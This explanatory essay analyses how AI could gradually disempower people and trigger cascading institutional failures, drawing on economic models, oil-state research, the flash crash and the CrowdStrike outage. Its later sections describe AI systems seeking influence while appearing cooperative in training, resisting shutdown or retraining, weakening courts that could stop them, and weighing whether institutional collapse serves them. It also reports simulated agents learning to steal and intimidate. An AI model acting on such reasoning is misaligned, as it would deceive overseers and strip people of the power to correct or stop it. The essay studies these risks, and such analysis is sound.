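Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, sees "relatively little displacement" so far, but also signs that AI is replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The data on pay are mixed. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, but hourly compensation in nonfarm businesses, which includes benefits, rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation in the year to the third quarter.

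All this is evidence that people have not yet lost much of their economic importance. It is weak evidence about the future, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages stay healthy until shortly before they collapse. The figures also don't distinguish between income from AI and income from other capital, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy separately.

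### Companies that serve one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 piece by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how an economy might carry on without people. In his scenario, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and the last human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

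For a time people benefit, because the web of companies sells them excellent goods very cheaply. The companies loosely aim to maximise production, but their real objectives are opaque parameters that training shaped to reward productive business. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Directors can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or only appease them. Courts can't help, because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers and prices have never been lower. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

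Critch tells three versions of the story. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in the third the banks automate and keep up. Governments also try harder to regulate in the third, but countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, so the strict countries relax theirs. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce drives each of them. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there no matter who is in front. Fixing one company's AI would be like distracting one walker, so he recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well.

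Production for its own sake doesn't prove that people have lost control. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, a fully automated economy ends up reinvesting 56 per cent of its output, because machines that build machines are such a good investment. In their model, a human household owns everything and chooses this freely, and its consumption still grows by 18 per cent a year. An outsider would see factories mostly supplying other factories whether or not people had lost control, so the difference is whether the owners could redirect the output.

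Critch's story needs a reason why owners lose control of their companies, because software that truly served shareholders could keep a company competitive, pay them, and warn them where the industry was heading. Competition might lead directors to give up oversight gradually. For example, a board that reviews large deals every week loses some of them to a rival that reviews them every month, so it switches to monthly reviews, and the rival then stops reviewing altogether. Every board would prefer that they all slowed down, but a board that slowed down alone would lose deals. Even then, if the software used this freedom to do things its owners would hate, its objective would be misspecified. Critch's story therefore depends more on faults in individual systems than Kulveit and colleagues' argument does.

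### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues think of a culture as a collection of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Many spread because they help people, as recipes and money do. The spread of harmful ones has been limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers eventually had none left. AI systems that write, recommend and learn from text could remove that limit by keeping an idea in circulation without human followers. They could also test variations of an idea much faster than societies learn to resist it.

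One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same personality in other companies' models. The harm was small, and the case only partly supports the argument, since Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating.

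People might not notice that they were losing cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence on the states around them. Human art could similarly flourish while AI systems produced and selected most of what shaped public life.

### States and their citizens

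Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues trace many public benefits to these needs, such as schools built to produce skilled workers and political rights extended to gain willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on officers who could refuse an order or join a coup. Automated police and armies would remove that risk, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it formed.

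A state gains financially from spending on its citizens' schooling and health care only when the extra tax revenue exceeds the cost. Suppose a state takes 30 per cent of output in tax, and schooling and health care for one citizen cost 10 and raise output by 50. The treasury gets 15 back, a gain of 5. If competition from AI cuts the added output to 20, the treasury gets back only 6 and loses 4.

| Added output | Tax returned | Treasury's gain | Whole economy's gain |
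|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | +5 | +40 |
| 20 | 6 | −4 | +10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −8.5 | −5 |

The state has no fiscal reason to provide the services once the output they add falls below about 33, although that output still exceeds their cost until it falls below 10. An AI system that maximised the treasury's surplus would therefore abolish them in the second row, where they still add twice what they cost. A system that maximised output would keep them in the second row but abolish them in the third. Only an objective that included the citizen's own welfare would protect them in both rows.

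Even if a state no longer needed its people's taxes, voters could still demand schools, and ministers might still believe that sick people should get treatment. States already spend heavily on people who will never work again, such as pensioners with dementia, so they clearly have reasons other than future tax revenue. But today's pensioners live among workers whose taxes the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested how well votes and ethics would protect these services if the state needed taxes from almost nobody.

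### The comparison with oil states

The closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from rents such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments become more independent of people they don't need to tax. A ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

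Several studies support this. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income. The economist Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than politics. He estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

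Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion the same year. They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't isolate the effect of oil, because the two countries already differed in many ways before they produced any. They followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became more authoritarian as it came to rely on oil and minerals. Generally they did not, and some tests suggested that resources helped democracy. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that studying such a long period hid a change. Foreign companies took much of the oil income until the 1970s, when governments seized control of it, and Andersen and Ross found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after that.

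If they are right, the harm depends on who receives the money. Profits from AI might go to private companies, which, unlike an oilfield, could move abroad, and a government that had to bargain with them might be weak instead of autocratic. The evidence also comes mainly from dictatorships that failed to become democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its people heavily and relies on their work.

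Oil states also suggest that a government may keep providing services even when it has no fiscal reason to. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia provide free schooling and health care to citizens whose wages they don't tax. Those citizens gave up political influence more than material comfort. But the rulers of these states have reason to fear an angry population, and they still need human soldiers, police and officials. An AI-funded state with automated security might need none of them, so AI could have a larger effect than the oil states suggest.

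### Why the three may worsen one another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state could correct the economy, or that culture could correct the state, because influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that earn more by replacing people would have a similar reason to campaign for rules that allow it, and more money to campaign with.

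A remedy in one system can also increase the strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. The payments would replace people's lost wages but not the bargaining power that came with work. Citizens would rely on the state for income when it no longer needed their labor, and a later government could cut the payments. If the state instead regulated AI's influence on culture, it would gain power over how citizens see the state.

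The same incentives act on all three systems at once. Companies and states adopt AI to compete with their rivals, and individuals turn to it because it is patient and always available. A country that kept people in these roles might fall behind, although critics reply that people who saw the shift to AI coming would organise to stop it.

### What a superintelligence would add

Even a superintelligence with a perfectly specified objective might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because if it faithfully served each company and ministry that used it, it would only help them compete harder. A misspecified objective would make the situation worse in several ways.

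A superintelligence could replace people in most offices within a few years, before voters had used their remaining influence to secure a share of the output. It would also pursue its own objective in the economy. Human owners of machines can choose to be generous, and even selfish owners can consume only a limited amount. A system whose objective was to expand computing capacity would have unlimited demand for land and electricity, and could outbid people for both. Finally, the economy, culture and state can correct one another only if they don't all fail in the same way. If companies, broadcasters and ministries all ran copies of one system, its objective would leave out the same things in all of them.

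Even this might not lead to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or grow richer but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. They compare people in the second condition to cattle on an industrial farm. Neither condition is a collapse, because somebody or something still governs, produces and coordinates.

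Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states that failed to support basic human needs have eventually collapsed, because they relied on the people they were failing. AI would remove that dependence, so a state that served nobody could last. On this reasoning, collapse is more likely while people are losing power than afterwards, because institutions still need them to comply but have less to offer them.

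The wage table gives a rough idea of that period. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 10 per cent. As machines go from doing 58 per cent of tasks to 82 per cent, output rises by 40 per cent, but tax revenue falls by about a fifth because most income has shifted to capital, which is taxed less. The government would have less money for courts, police and benefits just as workers lost almost two-thirds of their pay. In Granovetter's terms, many people's thresholds for breaking the rules would fall at the same time.

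By the same figures, the government could afford to prevent this. A tax of about 42 per cent on capital income would restore both its revenue and workers' take-home pay, and still leave the owners of machines with two and a half times what they had before. This assumes that the tax doesn't drive investment abroad, and that the government introduces it while it can still make the owners pay.

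## How failures spread from one institution to others

A government that has lost a fifth of its tax revenue has to cut spending. If it closes half its courts, businesses wait years for a judge to order payment of an unpaid bill. Banks then lend less to businesses that might not get paid, and some of those businesses fail and stop paying tax. A cascade is a chain like this, in which each failure raises the chance of the next. Link 5 of the pathway requires a cascade that reaches most of a society before people can stop it.

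### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose each failed institution causes R further failures, on average, before people repair it. One failure then causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total number of failures is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until every institution has failed. Small changes in R matter far more when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

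R depends on how fast people repair institutions as well as how fast damage spreads. If a failed institution causes 0.3 further failures a week and takes three weeks to repair, R is 0.9. Repairing it in two weeks would lower R to 0.6 and the expected total from 10 failures to 2.5, while taking four weeks would raise R to 1.2. Because slow repair helps failures spread, links 4 and 5 are hard to separate. No real society has a single R, since the failure of a payment system does more damage than the failure of a museum.

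### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks of this kind. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. The researchers removed some nodes at random from the first network, which disabled their partners in the second. That cut other nodes off from the second network's main cluster, which disabled their partners in the first, and the process continued until no more nodes failed.

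A single random network whose nodes have four links each on average keeps a main cluster, which shrinks gradually, until it has lost three-quarters of its nodes. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse once the initial loss passes about 39 per cent. Just before that point, 31 per cent of the nodes still work at the end of the cascade, but just after it practically none do. A few highly connected hubs make a single network more robust, because random failures seldom hit them, but they make a pair more fragile, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner. Cascades just past the tipping point take many rounds, which could give people time to step in if each round is slow enough to notice.

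Societies fit this model only loosely. Its links are random, every node depends on exactly one partner, and nobody repairs anything or finds a substitute. In reality, hospitals have generators, and courts can go back to paper. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a 2010 account of the same model, also covers networks that only partly depend on each other. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found in the same year that weak enough dependence makes the collapse gradual rather than sudden. Backups can therefore affect how suddenly a society fails as well as how much of it fails. But the model also leaves out fear. Depositors may empty a sound bank because they have read about an unsound one, even if the two banks have no dealings with each other.

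### Speed and thin reserves

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous. By 2.30 pm, the value of offers to buy E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, had dropped from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Two minutes later, an investment firm's program began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

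The program sold contracts at a fixed fraction of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's warning that high volume does not reliably indicate liquidity, the ease of finding a buyer. In effect, the program used volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, and that estimate failed when buyers were scarcest.

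Traders who profit from price gaps between markets then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the regulators (Chilton, 2010), describes widespread disruption within minutes and finds no single culprit. Some shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and by 3 pm most prices were close to their earlier levels. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders he placed that day, so the official account of the causes was probably incomplete.

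Machine speed raises R if it speeds up damage but not repair. In the earlier example, if damage rose from 0.3 failures a week to 0.3 a day and repairs still took three weeks, R would be 6.3. But repair can be automatic too, as with the five-second pause, which helped the market more than any regulator could have in that time.

The market was also vulnerable because it had lost more than half of its usual buying offers before the big sale began. Other institutions keep different reserves, such as cash, inventory or empty beds. Suppose ten hospitals have 100 beds and 80 patients each. If one closes, each of the others has room for the nine or so extra patients it receives. If every hospital has 95 patients, a closure sends about 11 patients to each of the other nine, which have only five free beds each, so all nine overflow. An AI system with a target for cost per patient would push every hospital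 towards 95 patients, because an empty bed costs money every day and helps only in an emergency.

### Shared software and shared errors

A fault in something that many institutions share can break all of them at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software check for a 21st input value when it had received only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but more than eight million machines had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. They were under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but included computers at hospitals and airlines.

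Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains that technicians had to go to computers and repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online ten days after the outage.

If N institutions fail together, the expected total number of failures rises from 1/(1 − R) to N/(1 − R). R itself probably rises as well, because institutions that would normally help one another are in trouble at the same time. For example, a hospital whose computers fail can send patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless that hospital uses the same software and has lost its computers too.

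AI models can share faults even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, they may share a larger proportion of them.

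Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20 per cent got none. Shared errors also weaken monitoring. A model that grades another model's answers tends to accept the mistakes it would have made itself, so ten monitors that miss the same mistakes catch few more than one would.

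*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally good models removes only about 15 per cent of the variance in their errors, compared with 67 per cent if the errors were independent.

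These figures partly reflect how researchers define agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance, even if they share no flaw. Similarly, an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The cause of a joint failure may not matter at first to the institutions that rely on the models, but it affects the remedy, because buying from several suppliers won't help if the questions are simply hard. If the models themselves are at fault, developers might be able to choose models whose errors differ. Many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, according to research that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) builds on.

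Shared errors also do less damage if people don't copy them. Spiro checked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had drifted towards the models' mistakes after ChatGPT appeared, and found no detectable effect. But these were unusually skilled forecasters, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

A shared system can also make many institutions safer at once. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and suggests in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that protecting many different computer systems may partly come down to protecting and updating one AI layer that they share. A good update to that layer would then protect all of them. But CrowdStrike's software was also a shared security layer, and in 2024 a faulty update to it crashed computers at many institutions at once.

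### Lost skill

People can limit a cascade by doing a failed system's work themselves, provided they still know how. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after the centres started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that differences between patients or seasons may explain part of the drop, because the study compared two periods without random assignment.

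A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the improvement disappeared when they stopped using it. The evidence that a few months of assistance erodes skill is therefore mixed, and neither study covers doctors who have relied on AI for a decade or who trained with it from the start.

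Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used a mathematical model to explore longer dependence. If H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work they hand to AI, skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting and ε a small capacity to relearn from nothing. The first term shrinks when people delegate more, because they practise less. It also shrinks when skill is already low, which makes a lost skill very slow to recover. People delegate more when AI outperforms them and when others delegate.

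In the simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 while AI was less than 80 per cent as capable as a human expert, then fell steeply, to 0.16 when AI was 90 per cent as capable. At that level, people's skill fell to 0.13 if the AI never failed, but only to 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubled their remaining skill. Park and colleagues say the threshold is hypothetical and has not been observed. They also based one of the model's forgetting rates on the Polish study, so the model overstates the loss of skill in medicine if the Norwegian result is more typical.

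If the model is roughly right, though, people who rely on an AI system that works perfectly for 20 years could lose the ability to do its work themselves, like the benefits office with nobody able to assess a claim by hand, whereas monthly breakdowns would keep them in practice. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) warns of the same loss in companies that replace staff with AI, but the argument is conceptual, the evidence comes mainly from software development, and the paper doesn't measure the effect.

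### Societies of AI agents

As AI systems deal more with one another, failures could pass between them without going through people. Researchers have begun to study this with small groups of AI agents. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents drew money from a shared pool that started at $120, grew back between rounds and collapsed if it fell to $12. Agents with equal power kept the pool close to its capacity over 12 rounds. When some had power over others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that share a fishery also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. In the harshest setting, fishing alone cannot keep all five agents alive.

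The company Emergence AI built five identical simulated towns of ten agents each and ran them for up to 15 days. Agents had to earn a digital currency to survive. They could propose and vote on laws, but nothing forced them to obey, and their tools included theft and violence. Four towns each used one company's models, and the fifth mixed all four. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) reports these results:

| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
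|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| GPT | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead after 4 days) | 183 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The GPT agents discussed plans for cooperation but ran out of energy because none of them did the work. Their town failed with almost no wrongdoing, while the Gemini agents broke rules constantly and all survived. In the mixed town, Claude agents learned to steal and intimidate, which they had not done among themselves. A safety test of a single model could therefore miss behaviour that appears only when it interacts with other models.

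Each set of models had only one town, so luck may account for much of the difference between the towns. Real institutions also have courts and police with some power to enforce rules, and the agents may have treated the exercise as a game. The towns are better evidence that misconduct can spread between AI agents than of how any particular model would behave in an economy.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

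Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe has a single source, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker, which affects nearly every system at once and becomes harder to stop as it gains resources. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that each do limited damage in their own area. These harms interact and make society less able to absorb shocks, until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

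She illustrates the accumulative kind with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. By then, fake and personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design dangerous pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens closely, and many people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival economic blocs have split world trade. The collapse then unfolds in six steps:

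1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.
2. Blackouts cut essential services to billions of people.
3. Financial markets, already unstable, crash.
4. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
5. Small faults in AI systems grow worse in the turmoil and spread to healthcare and communications.
6. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

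The attack in the first step looks like deliberate misuse, but a bad software update or an AI system that diverted electricity for its own purposes could start the same sequence. A bigger weakness is that people would try to stop every step, and the scenario doesn't include an estimate of how likely they are to fail. Kasirzadeh presents it as a thought experiment and calls for simulations to test and refine it.

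She also answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic does support her point about connection, but it is poor evidence that a global crisis would cause collapse. Governments and currencies kept working in most countries, and the same connections helped scientists share data and produce vaccines within a year.

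### Correlated automation failure

Christiano describes a faster ending in the second half of *What failure looks like*. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so helps them gain it. Meanwhile, society automates so much that it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. A local shock then occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems stop doing their jobs, which makes the disturbance larger and puts other systems in situations where they also fail or no longer gain by cooperating, and the failures multiply.

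He calls this a correlated automation failure. As in the tax example, each system that stops cooperating can make it worthwhile for the next to stop, even if they never communicate. The version with influence-seeking systems depends on claims about their motives. In a milder version that doesn't, systems trained for normal conditions may all make mistakes when the same change in conditions affects them all.

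Christiano worries that people who deal well with small failures may never experience a medium-sized one serious enough to make them change course. This isn't inevitable, since organisations sometimes learn from near misses. But if automation keeps growing while small failures stay small, the first large failure could come when nobody can do the work by hand.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak thinks that if AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is a combination of many failures, which he calls a "hot mess." He compares this to the First World War, which none of the participants meant to turn into four years of global conflict. The failures he lists include accidents short of catastrophe, rising inequality, loss of trust, and abrupt swings between rapid AI deployment and popular backlash.

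In his example, people blame AI for large job losses. The backlash slows the construction of data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts all new models to national security and the laboratories' own research. Rumours spread about what the secret models can do, China starts a secret programme of its own, and the two countries enter a race like the one to build the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

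Several links in this chain are attempts to make things safer. For example, the restrictions are a response to a real attack, but they also create the secrecy that frightens China. Repair doesn't always lower R, because a hasty repair can cause the next failure. The scenario doesn't require a misspecified superintelligence, and it ends in war before institutions have decayed very far. It therefore supports the whole pathway less than it supports the claim that moderate problems can combine.

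Such combinations require several things to go wrong together, which is more likely when they share a cause. Suppose a society faces five strains, each with a 20 per cent chance of occurring in a given decade, and can cope with any two. If the strains are independent, three or more coincide about 6 per cent of the time. Now suppose a common cause has a 50 per cent chance of arising, and that each strain has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if it does and none if it does not. Each strain still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but three or more now coincide about 16 per cent of the time. One AI system at work in banks, broadcasters and ministries could be such a common cause.

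### Why disruptions so far have stopped

Each real disruption described here ended, and people learned from it. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. CrowdStrike added checks and began releasing this type of update in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines first. Banks, power grids and computer networks suffer smaller failures all the time, and almost none spread far.

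This record is some evidence about R, though less than it might seem. Suppose the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. At R = 0.9, 83 per cent of cascades stop at ten failures or fewer. Even at R = 1.1, where a cascade can grow without limit, 82 per cent die out. Ten contained disruptions in a row would happen about 14 per cent of the time at R = 1.1, so a handful of famous cases can't rule out an R above 1. A hundred in a row would be practically impossible. The long record of ordinary failures is therefore strong evidence that R has been below 1 in the conditions people have lived under so far.

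A cascade would end in collapse only if the conditions that contained these earlier failures changed. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update within hours, and nothing in the update prevented this. Technicians still had electricity, telephones and working computers, and they knew how to repair the broken ones. In the 2010 flash crash, investors had a rough idea of what companies were worth without consulting the trading programs, so they bought when prices became absurdly low. A misspecified superintelligence could keep causing damage after people noticed it, and could adapt to their repairs. If it also ran the systems they needed for those repairs, and they had lost the skill to work without it, they would lose the usual ways of containing a failure just as the failure began.

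People can keep R down by holding reserves, buying from different suppliers, releasing updates in stages and practising working without AI. Like empty hospital beds, these measures cost money even when nothing is going wrong, so an AI system told only to cut costs would tend to remove them.

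## Whether a superintelligence would have reason to weaken institutions

A superintelligence might do better if some institutions failed, because people would use them to stop it. In most of the mechanisms described so far, institutions break down as a side effect, and the system would do just as well if they survived. For example, a system that removes hospitals' spare beds gains nothing from the emergency that follows.

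### Institutions as obstacles

An engineer who notices that a widely used AI system is doing harm can't do much about it alone. A regulator or court has to order a shutdown, and the companies that run the system have to obey. Allied governments have to order shutdowns too, or copies will keep running abroad. If companies no longer reliably obey court orders, the engineer's warning may not stop the system, even if it is correct.

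Being shut down or given a new objective would keep a system from achieving its current one, so many kinds of system would have an instrumental reason to avoid both. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general worry that very intelligent agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans". Such power is relative, so a system can gain it by making people less able to act together as well as by acquiring money and computers.

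This reasoning doesn't apply to every system. A program that only has to finish some translations by Friday loses nothing if a regulator bans it months later. Even a system with a long-term objective may find it easier to stay popular, so that nobody wants to stop it, than to undermine the people who could. An open attack on a court might also provoke the shutdown order the system was trying to avoid.

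The same institutions are also useful to the system. A judge who could order a data centre to close also enforces its electricity contract. The system would therefore gain most from a court that settled commercial disputes as well as before but no longer ruled against AI systems. However, the damage might not stay confined to AI cases. If a government ignores one ruling to protect a valuable AI company, landlords and employers learn that people can ignore rulings, and the evasion can spread as it does in Granovetter's model.

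### Systems that seek influence

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone gives a system an ambitious objective. Training tries a huge number of ways of making decisions and keeps those that score well, whatever the reason. OpenAI gives the example of a game-playing program that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

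Suppose that training produces a system that aims for influence, by which Christiano means control over events, including control of armies. It would score well, because systems that score well get put to use. In a later comment, Christiano describes a system whose goal is to have paperclips in the very distant future. It works out that it must do well in training to get them, so it does, and training keeps it. Its scores look the same as those of a system that does what its developers intended.

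Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. Jan Kulveit, later lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in a comment that influence-seeking may take more computation than just doing the task, in which case developers could partly suppress it by penalising wasted computation.

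Developers would struggle to remove influence-seeking AI systems. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking systems to an immune system, and argues that they work only while the people or programs doing the suppressing understand more than the systems they are trying to suppress. Once AI systems outthink people, other AI systems have to do the suppressing, and training may select for influence-seeking in them too.

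An influence-seeker would cooperate with institutions only while doing so benefited it. At first it would gain most by being useful, for example by earning money for its owners or giving sensible policy advice. That could change once society had become unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, because the system might then gain more from its position after a catastrophe than from staying in good standing before one. Christiano also describes a quiet version of such a failure, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and respond, but their response fails too because it relies on the same automated systems.

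The AI researcher Richard Ngo returned to the post about a year later and lowered his confidence in this scenario because he found it too vague. It doesn't specify whether AI systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before people could no longer recover, or how closely the systems would have to cooperate. Christiano had conceded that any precise story of catastrophe is very unlikely to happen.

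Recent findings support one step in the argument, that models can take account of how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, the model sometimes reasoned unprompted that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as ones its developers wanted. OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked its developers to exclude its outputs from training. These findings show that the reasoning in Christiano's paperclip example now occurs in real models, though they are not evidence that the models seek influence.

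### What the system would lose

A superintelligence would also have a strong reason to keep institutions working. Its data centres need constant electricity and new chips every few years. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and each of those machines has more than 100,000 parts. Someone has to mine the materials, repair the power lines and pay the suppliers. If a collapse stopped this work, the superintelligence could not keep running.

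Whether a superintelligence would have reason to weaken institutions depends partly on whether machines could maintain themselves without people. Suppose that with institutions intact, people have a 40 per cent chance of changing or stopping the system over the next ten years, so it has a 60 per cent chance of continuing to pursue its objective. If institutions break down, people's chance of stopping it falls to 5 per cent, but it can continue only if the machines can supply and repair themselves.

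| Chance that machines can maintain themselves | System continues, institutions intact | System continues, institutions broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1% |
| 40% | 60% | 38% |
| 80% | 60% | 76% |

With these invented figures, the system does better with broken institutions once the chance that machines can maintain themselves passes about 63 per cent. If people were 90 per cent likely to stop the system, that threshold would fall to about 11 per cent. If they were only 5 per cent likely to stop it, a collapse would never improve its prospects. Better oversight can therefore give a badly aligned system more reason to break institutions, but it also makes people more likely to stop the system first.

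Partial self-sufficiency wouldn't help a superintelligence much. Machines that could do 99 per cent of the work but couldn't make one essential part for an electrical transformer would keep running only until their spares ran out.

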